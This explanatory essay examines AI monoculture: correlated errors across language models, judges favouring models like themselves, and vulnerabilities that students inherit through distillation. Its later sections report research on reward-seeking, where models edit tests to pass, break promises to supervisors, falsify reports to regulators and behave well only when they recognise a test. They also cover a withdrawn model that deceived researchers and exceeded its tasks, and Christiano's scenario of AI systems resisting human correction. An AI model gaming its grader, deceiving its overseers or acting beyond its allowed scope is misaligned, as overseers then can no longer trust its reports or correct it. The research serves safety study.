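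Overlapping errors are a particular problem when one model checks another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had a large model from the Chinese developer Qwen grade other models' written answers without an answer key. It marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent for a model from Meta's Llama family. On the multiple-choice version, which the researchers scored against the right answers, the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

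Choosing a judge from another company reduces this favouritism but may not remove it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, including those from other developers, and underrated models that were more accurate.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each use a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. With language models, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people.

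Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, so the 20 percent may not all be error. Similarity also had benefits in the simulation. Firms hired the best people when they used each developer's newest model, although those models made more similar choices than randomly selected models did. When all firms used one model, the applicants who got offers had several to choose from and ended up in jobs they liked better. But applying widely helped less, as sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose their models at random.

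### What counts as independence

Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that estimates like these depend heavily on how the researcher defines independence. All three had worked on the subject before. Garg co-authored Kim and colleagues' study, and Raghavan had worked with Kleinberg.

Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models have no connection except that both find the same questions hard:

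| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Both models are wrong | 1% | 25% | 13% |

Suppose two models are each wrong on 30 percent of questions and both wrong on 13 percent, and that this overlap arises only because some questions are harder than others. A researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and might conclude that the models share a weakness. The extra 4 points are the variance in difficulty across questions, the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for programs that fail together.

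A tempting wrong answer has a similar effect. If 75 percent of wrong answers to every four-option question went to one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, two otherwise unconnected models would choose the same wrong answer on 59 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues found almost exactly this rate of agreement on HELM.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so their estimates also cover how tempting each wrong answer is. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent overlap disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed to agree slightly less than expected.

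But this method can also hide real overlap, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the overlap vanished because a question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The overlap reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement.

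They take the Hugging Face results as evidence of some monoculture, because the language models formed two groups that neither accuracy nor subject could explain, and that seemed to follow developer and model family. They leave the question open for HELM, which covers 72 models in their analysis, because those models may be too alike for anyone to tell. A study of 50 language models, described in a catalogue entry, Human-AI Coevolution's *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, also reached a middle position, finding that the models were similar but that rewording a request produced some variety.

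For someone who wants a backup, how often two models fail together matters more than why. In the example above, a second model catches 17 of the first one's 30 errors per hundred questions and misses 13, whether or not the remaining overlap is attributed to difficulty. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. A different paradigm might help if a question is hard only for language models, but no alternative will help if it is hard for any system. Data from language models alone can't distinguish the two cases.

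### Flawed questions

Mistakes in the tests could also explain part of the trend towards more similar errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper traces this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

More accurate models agree more often on questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong on 2 percent of questions, and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that answer correctly 70 percent of the time will give the same answer on 38 percent of the questions where both are marked wrong, slightly above the 33 percent expected by chance. For two models that answer correctly 95 percent of the time, the figure is 87 percent, because on most of the questions where both are marked wrong, both are right and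 the key is wrong.

This can't explain much of the trend Goel and colleagues found, since one of their tests was so hard that the Llama model in the grading example got only about half the questions right. But it will make the overlap harder to measure as models improve, unless researchers correct the tests.

### What predicts joint failure

Customers choosing two models would like to know which pairs will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from how models write, using 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests.

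Their measure relies on file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. Two answers that take up 1,000 bytes each when compressed separately have few patterns in common if they take up 1,900 when compressed together, and many if they take up only 1,300. The researchers divide the extra space the second answer needs by the compressed size of the larger answer, which gives distances of 0.9 and 0.3 in these two cases. They repeat the calculation with the characters of each answer shuffled and subtract the distance predicted from the shuffled versions, so that models don't count as similar just because their answers are equally long or use the same letters.

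The researchers compared these distances with the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation between pairs. With the compression measure held fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

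To estimate chance agreement, Tieman and Markou looked at how often the other models that got a question wrong chose the same answer. This partly answers Jo and colleagues' objection because it accounts for tempting wrong answers. Choosing models for diversity brought a small but useful gain. Groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, and slightly more correct ones.

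Training data is another likely cause of shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that one dataset can sometimes produce several models that fail independently. Retraining a model with different random choices may fix an error that came from the random choices the algorithm made during training, but it won't fix an error caused by a gap in the data.

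They illustrate the second problem with a small group of well-qualified people who don't appear in the data. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to such a group, and five banks all train their loan software on the same 10,000 records. There is a 37 percent chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case all five banks may reject its members. If each bank had its own 10,000 records, the chance that all five sets left the group out would be 0.7 percent. The chance would also be 0.7 percent if the banks pooled the five sets, so the protection comes from the additional data and doesn't require the banks to use different software.

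Developers of language models all train them on large parts of the public internet. Spiro lists this shared text as one possible reason the models make similar forecasts, along with similar training methods and the transformer architecture, but has no data to show how much each contributes. If the shared text is the main reason, a new company that trains another model on it will add little diversity.

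### Weaknesses that models inherit

Developers often train a smaller or cheaper model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama. Students acquire some of their teacher's skills. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) investigated whether students also become vulnerable to the same attacks as their teacher in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*.

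Security tests usually measure how often attacks succeed against each model separately. These researchers instead counted how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models, then divided that number by the size of the group. A low score means the models share weaknesses. If the target is 17 models in a group of 20, the score is 0.05 when one attack breaks all 17 and 0.85 when each needs its own.

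The researchers first tried this on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. A group with several architectures scored higher than groups in which only the starting values or the training procedure varied. After the researchers trained 20 of the varied networks on labels from a single teacher, it took substantially fewer attacks to break 85 percent of the group. Attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before, so testing each network separately would have revealed almost no change.

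Among language models, groups of students that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 or from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also had lower estimated scores than the corresponding groups of parent models. The scores are estimates because no search can cover every possible attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues identified some of the students from public descriptions that say their training data came from Claude.

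Language models with different names, developers and architectures can share a weakness because they were trained on the outputs of the same teacher model. Corn breeders had a similar problem in 1970, when nearly all of their many inbred lines carried the same cytoplasm.

### Competition between developers

Competition might make language models more different, as companies look for customers that their rivals serve badly. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical model by Raghavan in which this happens. Producers in it gain from being accurate and from being different from the rest, so a producer may do better with a less accurate language model that its competitors don't use.

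*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows how competition can make language models more alike. In its model, developers choose which abilities to improve, and a leaderboard combines the results into one score, using the same weights for every developer. Each developer then has a reason to invest in the improvements that raise its rank the most. As a result, even developers with very different technologies can end up with the same mix of strengths, although they can also specialise if their technologies make different abilities much easier to improve.

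If a leaderboard gives nearly all its weight to mathematics and coding and almost none to medical advice, competing developers may all neglect medicine. Their models will then tend to fail on the same patients, even if the developers share no data or code. This supports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks narrow research. It also suggests a fairly easy remedy, because leaderboards could change their weights or give credit for correct answers to questions that other models get wrong. The result comes from a mathematical model, though, and real developers also compete on price, speed and contracts with particular industries.

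### An outage at one supplier and a flaw in every model

Many businesses depend on a few AI suppliers, which exposes them to two risks that are easy to confuse. A supplier's service may stop because of a technical fault, a bankruptcy or a legal dispute. It may also keep running but give bad answers because of a weakness that other suppliers' models share.

A second supplier is good protection against the first risk. If two services are each down 0.1 percent of the time (about nine hours a year) and fail independently, both will be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. The actual overlap would be larger, because suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company. The second supplier also needs enough spare capacity to take on the first one's customers, which GE did not have when airlines grounded aircraft with Pratt's engines.

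Adding a second system as a check helps much less when both systems share a weakness, as with the hospital that checked one language model's summaries with another. In the example with easy and hard questions, the second model missed 43 percent of the first one's errors.

| What goes wrong | A second language model supplier | A system of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's service stops | Helps, if it has spare capacity | Helps, if it can do the task |
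| One supplier's model has a flaw of its own | Usually helps | Helps, if it can do the task |
| Language models share a weakness | Helps little | May help, but nobody has measured how much |

An outage is also immediately obvious, whereas a shared weakness can persist for years because the models' matching answers seem to confirm each other. Regulators' usual checks might not find it. The blogger elmerdata points out in *Algorithmic Monoculture* that audits of hiring software test whether a tool treats demographic groups differently but ignore how many employers use it. A tool could pass at every company and still reject the same people at all of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboards should track how similar models' errors are, which would take little extra work because the leaderboards already have the models' answers.

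### Comparisons with other kinds of system

Nearly all these studies compare deep learning systems with one another, so they can show that changing suppliers often adds little protection, but not that changing paradigms would add more. Even their evidence on architecture is limited. Goel and colleagues mention that models with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not differ enough to increase diversity, but mixing architectures did help in the experiment with handwritten digits.

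In one experiment outside deep learning, Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict from survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used 15 neural networks, 40 random forests (which combine the votes of many simple decision trees) and two logistic regression models (which use a standard statistical formula). When the researchers analysed only the random forests, the models' errors seemed unrelated. The overlap among the forests' errors appeared only as the researchers added the other kinds of model, and finally some artificial ones with independent errors.

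This is a good reason to include other kinds of system in such studies, since errors common to one kind are hard to see without others for comparison. But the experiment was meant to test the measurement, so it gives little idea of how much safer a mixed pair would be. All 57 models also learned from the same data, and none used hand-written rules.

On Spiro's 568 questions, the combined forecast of people on the website Metaculus had about half the average squared error of the best language model. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, however, those people tended to be wrong in the same subject areas as the models. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, human reviewers would be less independent of language models than they seem. The evidence is weak because it consists of one correlation across five subject areas, which disappeared in the smaller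 set of later questions.

These comparisons leave out symbolic programs, probably in part because few could attempt the tests. A program with rules about drug doses can't answer 12,000 exam questions on law, history and physics. Researchers could compare symbolic programs with language models on narrower tasks that both can do, such as checking prescriptions or verifying calculations. They could then count how many of the errors shared by several language models are caught by a symbolic program.

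## Whether a shared training method could produce shared misalignment

A misaligned system pursues something other than what its makers intend, and it may be very good at it. By contrast, language models that give the same wrong answers are still mostly doing their intended job. In the long-term form of the resilience argument, misalignment is the shared defect. The leading laboratories train their models in similar ways, so if that training makes one model misaligned, it could do the same to all of them.

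### Many automated systems failing at once

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how shared misalignment could end in catastrophe without a single all-powerful machine. Developers choose systems that perform well, and some may do so because they seek influence and good performance is a way to gain it while people are in charge. These systems would behave as intended only as long as doing so helped them gain influence. Meanwhile, people would hand over more and more work to AI, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together.

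A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause a few AI systems to stop behaving as intended. The resulting disruption could put other systems in situations unlike any in their training, so that they start to fail too. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". It can happen even if the systems don't communicate or have the same goal, as long as they respond badly to the same circumstances.

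On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees" and later wanting to undo it. By then they would have no other options, and the AI systems could stop them. That ability to resist would make this lock-in worse than any of the historical cases, including petrol engines, which are taking decades to replace.

Christiano's essay is an argument about what could happen, published before any system was capable enough to test it. Researchers have since found a possible shared defect in reinforcement learning, which all the leading laboratories use.

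### How training could teach a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists this method as one of three standard ways to make a text-predicting model more useful, along with training on example answers and on human feedback.

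A grader can only approximate what the developers want. A model asked to write a working program, for example, may also earn full marks by tampering with the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. On most training tasks, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a model that does what its developers intend. Both get the same score, so training on those tasks cannot penalise reward-seeking.

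Tests of alignment have a similar problem, because a test is also a kind of grader. Suppose half of a laboratory's candidate models do what their developers intend, a quarter misbehave openly, and a quarter are reward-seekers that recognise the test and behave perfectly during it. If the test catches 90 percent of the openly misbehaving models, reward-seekers make up 32 percent of the models that pass, up from 25 percent before the test. Real reward-seekers would sometimes misjudge what a test rewards, so the test would catch some of them.

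### Whose preferences the model follows

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested which kind of model they had by creating conflicts between the grader and other people. They used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a single run of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

They didn't simply tell the model in its instructions what the grader wanted, because it might have recognised a test. Instead, they trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, news articles and research papers. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used a given style:

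gap = (rate when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't)

If a model uses a style 80 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The documents had to describe what both sides wanted because, when they described only one side, models generalised its preferences to everyone else. For the main results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, a scale on which differences near 0 and 100 percent count for more.

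They repeated this for three trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. This required 36 retrained models for each snapshot. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which showed that later snapshots were more sensitive to the grader in particular. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

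Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tried honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often models broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
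|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and about 68 in the late one. The late snapshot already broke the promise in most cases before the researchers retrained it, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but not when it learned that OpenAI's leadership rewarded honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, switching the documents also made a small difference early in the run and a large one later.

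This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more reward-seeking. But the tasks were mostly short, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. Højmark and colleagues also stress that all their evidence of an increase comes from one run.

### Why varied training might make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests that training models on a wider variety of tasks could encourage reward-seeking, though developers might hope it would prevent it. It presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, and seeking reward is one of them.

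Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can earn them in only 100. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn rewards in all 100,000 attempts either way, so variety weakens the narrow tricks but not this habit.

Doing what the developers intend also works on every kind of task, so varied tasks alone don't favour reward-seeking over good behaviour. Reward-seeking scores higher on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, so more accurate graders would shrink its advantage.

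The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to reach a similar hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. A developer who tried to prevent this by making reward-seeking rarer at the start would have to keep making it rarer as the variety of tasks grew.

If these models are right, the pressure applies to every laboratory that wants a general-purpose system, because such a system must be trained on many kinds of task. Training on diverse tasks would then make the resulting AI systems more alike in at least one respect.

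### One laboratory's practice or everyone's method

A shared defect can come from the design, like the carbon dioxide from petrol engines, or from one maker's production, like the contaminated metal in Pratt & Whitney's airliner engines. To show that reward-seeking comes from reinforcement learning itself, researchers would need to find it increasing in several laboratories' training runs. They would also need to train copies of one starting model to similar skill, some with reinforcement learning and some on example answers, and find the increase only in the copies trained with reinforcement learning. If the increase disappeared whenever a laboratory improved its graders, the cause would be the laboratory's practice.

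Nobody has run that full set of comparisons. The closest to a second laboratory's result is a blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), which describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the increase did not appear between them. That counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could just reflect a poor setup. OpenAI also probably trained o3 for much longer, so reward-seeking may appear only with more training than Olmo 3 received.

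Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in an Anthropic model. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of its grader without putting the grader's preferences ahead of its developers'.

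Redwood Research trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a Chinese company's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. The same kind of flawed training pushed both models in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Some of the difference may be due to the documents, which described OpenAI's grader and leadership even when the researchers used them on Kimi.

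In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) at Anthropic trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. With the first two scoring systems they tried, it learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included some models with no hidden behaviour. The auditor improved without raising many false alarms. It might have learned the earlier tricks without any general tendency to seek reward, but the example shows that a laboratory can use better graders to reduce this kind of cheating without abandoning reinforcement learning.

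The starting model may matter as well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviour that is already common receives more rewards and so becomes more common. Two laboratories that prepared their models differently could therefore get different results from the same training method.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same questions in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. All 60 versions turned out somewhat different. One described itself as the "Guardian Angel of China", and others claimed to have feelings. The experiment was informal, and the leading laboratories use outside graders, which should make their models more alike, so it shows only that the training algorithm alone doesn't determine what a model ends up pursuing.

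The evidence suggests that reward-seeking is a risk of heavy reinforcement learning with imperfect graders, but not an inevitable result of it. It could still be widespread, because all the laboratories have imperfect graders and compete to train more capable models.

### What OpenAI fell back on

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standard, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

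Customers lost little, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). OpenAI therefore relied on models of the same general kind when one failed.

That fallback is good if the problem was specific to GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps because of a badly designed grader. But if the problem came from a method that all these models share, the fallback is poor, and switching to another leading laboratory would not help much either. It isn't clear from the public reports which was the cause.

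The episode also counts somewhat against the premise that people discover defects only after a design dominates, since OpenAI found this one before release. But GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved openly enough to fail its tests, which a successful reward-seeker would pass.

If reward-seeking turned out to come from reinforcement learning, the nearest substitute might be a model trained with less of it. The early snapshots of o3 were much less sensitive to their grader than the late one. Developers already know how to make such a model, just as seed companies already knew how to pull tassels when they returned to that method. But the model would be less capable, and a laboratory that switched alone could lose customers to its rivals.

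The diversity that matters here may therefore be in training methods, which comparisons of suppliers, architectures and paradigms can miss. If developers replaced the transformer with another architecture but kept the same graders, training would still push the new models to produce answers that those graders score highly. A transformer trained only on example answers would not face that pressure, unless a reward-seeking model had written the examples.

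### The safety case for different kinds of AI

Hector Zenil and colleagues argue in the journal PNAS Nexus that diversity is a better safeguard than control. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), they use mathematical principles to show that a sufficiently powerful AI system will inevitably explore unplanned behaviour, so nobody can guarantee its alignment. They propose an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values, which they call "agentic neurodivergence". No system would dominate, and if one began to behave harmfully, the others could counterbalance it.

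The researchers tested this idea by giving AI systems different roles and then trying to push them towards extreme positions with provocative ethical questions. Some put human welfare first, some the environment, and some had no particular values. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but they would also be hard to correct if they were already misaligned. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers regard as more resilient.

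The mathematical result doesn't settle the question, because the risk could be very low even without a guarantee. If other AI systems can easily correct a model, they can also easily corrupt it. The diversity in the experiment came largely from the roles in the instructions. If the underlying models had learned to seek reward, giving one the role of an environmentalist would not remove that tendency.

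In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam makes a more political case. Naam considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many people to have access to many AI models. Naam thinks several competing laboratories are much better than one, and openly available models are better still, partly because they give defenders the tools to secure their own systems. Naam would also like developers to use each other's AIs to check one another. An earlier essay, *Two AI futures to choose from*, contrasts this plural approach with a future in which safety depends on perfectly designing a single extremely powerful AI.

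This is a strong argument against a single supplier. If the only supplier's model became misaligned, nobody else would have a comparable system to detect or resist it. But Naam's plural world could contain thousands of models all trained by the same method, and cross-checking protects less against a defect that the checkers share. Language models from different companies often do make the same mistakes.

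Naam would reconsider if one AI model could by itself pose a serious risk of human extinction, and the whole disagreement may depend on whether one could. As with the four imaginary designs, diversity makes it less likely that every system fails but more likely that at least one does. It therefore protects against a catastrophe like Christiano's, which requires many systems to fail together. But if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional powerful system adds to the danger, and a few carefully controlled ones would be safer.

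### The safety case for one paradigm

Knowledge accumulates faster when everyone works on the same kind of system, as with the F-35's engine and EDF's reactors. Something similar is happening with language models. In September 2026, for example, Ai2, the research institute that develops Olmo, described how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. If developers divided their efforts among four paradigms, safety researchers would have to do the same.

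Much of what researchers have learned might not carry over to a new paradigm. Højmark and colleagues' experiment works because a language model can absorb claims from documents and act on them. Researchers would need a different experiment to study reward-seeking in a system that doesn't learn from text. General findings about graders should carry over better, because any system that learns from rewards can learn to exploit mistakes in how people award them.

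Current models also do part of their reasoning in written text, which people or other programs can read for signs of deception. In the promise test, the late version of o3 often wrote that it was going to break its promise. A new paradigm might do all its reasoning in numbers that nobody can interpret. Readable reasoning is probably the best safety argument for keeping language models, but the advantage may not last. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines why models' written reasoning increasingly contains strange, seemingly nonsensical language. Koller proves that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers allows this drift to continue without limit, while training on example answers does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned to solve problems they could not solve before.

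Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the reward a model can expect to earn. A lab that wants readable reasoning from its most advanced models may therefore have to accept worse performance, which competition discourages. Written reasoning is also incomplete, as the hidden signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 show. A program that follows explicit rules would be easier to inspect than either written or hidden reasoning, so a new paradigm would not necessarily be harder to inspect.

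The dominant paradigm is also less well understood than its popularity suggests. Lambert says that open research on training models after the text-prediction stage has large gaps, and that the full process is quickly becoming too expensive for most outsiders to study. Safety researchers may all be working on language models without being able to examine the training that matters most.

The remaining objection is that every new paradigm brings its own hazards. Like corn with the Texas trait, a new kind of AI could have a flaw that existing tests don't cover. It might also become powerful before anyone had learned to control it, especially if its developers promoted it as a safer alternative. These dangers are much greater once people depend on a system than while researchers are studying it on a small scale. But another paradigm would be ready to replace misaligned AI only if researchers already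 knew how to align it, so keeping one in reserve would also mean funding safety research on it.

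## The alternatives to large language models in 2026

To replace large language models now, an alternative would have to write programs, answer questions and work through documents about as well as they do. The alternatives closest to them in ability use nearly the same technology. The most different approaches can so far do only a small part of this work.

### Other architectures for text

A transformer compares each piece of a text with every piece before it. A text of 1,000 pieces needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one ten times as long needs about 50 million, a hundred times as many. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it once per piece, so a text ten times as long takes only ten times the work. But a summary of fixed size can lose details, such as a phone number on the first page of a long contract, so developers often combine the two designs.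 IBM's Granite 4.0 models, from 2025, have nine state space layers for every transformer layer.

Text diffusion models save time differently, by refining a whole passage in rounds. A passage that takes a standard language model 1,000 steps might take a diffusion model 50 rounds. The American company Inception has sold such models since 2025, when it raised $50 million.

If someone found a flaw specific to the transformer, developers could probably switch to one of these designs fairly quickly. These alternatives would be much less useful against any other defect, because developers train them on the same text, with the same method and on the same chips as transformers.

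### Models that predict the physical world

A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models to build world models for video games because only "applications" seemed to be left in language model research.

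Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network of 1989, left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a world model company in Paris. LeCun thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it was three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

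LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small JEPA built with LeCun. An encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. A predictor takes that list and an action, such as moving a robot arm to the left, and estimates the list for the next frame. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the list for the real next frame. The system doesn't have to generate the frame itself, so it can ignore details that don't affect what happens next.

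This training has an easy but useless solution. If the encoder gives every frame the same list, every prediction is perfect. Maes and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as the lists depart from a well-spread, bell-shaped distribution:

training error = prediction error + 0.1 × penalty

To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal and predicts the results of many random sequences of actions. It keeps the sequences that end nearest the goal, tries variations on them and repeats the process. Then it carries out the first few actions and plans again, because its errors build up the further ahead it predicts.

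LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, a quarter as many as AlexNet, and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models that use a large pretrained vision network. But it was tested on simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position or moving between two rooms.

Larger versions have been slow. V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA for robots, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). A system that generates the pixels of each future frame needs about 4 minutes. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes earlier results in planning as "promising yet still limited". Other researchers are adopting the method quickly, though. By October, *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) had used LeWorldModel's design in a robot planner that combines learned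 and symbolic descriptions.

AMI has no product to judge. In September one of its vice-presidents said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

World models learn from different data than language models, but the rest of their technology is similar. Both parts of LeWorldModel, for example, are transformers. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that predicting the next piece of text is a form of JEPA. A JEPA learns from pairs of related observations, and in a language model each pair is the start of a document and its continuation.

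Balestriero and LeCun think better pairs, such as two descriptions of one scene, would teach a system more about the world and less about wording. They trained a text model with 109 million connections this way and compared it with an image model. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models, and on average about 1.8 of the ten matched. For the best language model, which has 72 billion connections, the average was about 1.5. This measures how similarly two models organise the world, but doesn't show whether the small text model could do any of the large one's work.

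The paper's main theorem is a mild reason for caution about using JEPAs as a backup. Under ideal conditions, JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, learn the same internal representation apart from a rotation. They would then be easy to connect, but they would also represent the same things as similar, and perhaps confuse the same things. The theorem doesn't cover errors, and real training doesn't fully meet its conditions, but it is a reason not to assume that a system will fail independently of others just because it was trained on video.

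### Learning mainly from trial and error

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after training the models on text. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, wants AI systems to learn mostly through reinforcement learning. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

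Three of those six had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which in 2019 could beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Much of the evidence for the method comes from games like this, which have a clear winner and can be played by a computer millions of times. Work in hospitals and law firms lacks both features. Ineffable will still use the industry's usual hardware, Nvidia GPUs at Google Cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). A system that learns almost everything from rewards could also be more prone to reward-seeking than a language model, because it depends more on accurate grading.

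Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, wants a bigger change. In July 2026 he left one start-up to found another, Oak Lab, and called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Oak Lab aims to build a system that learns continuously on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

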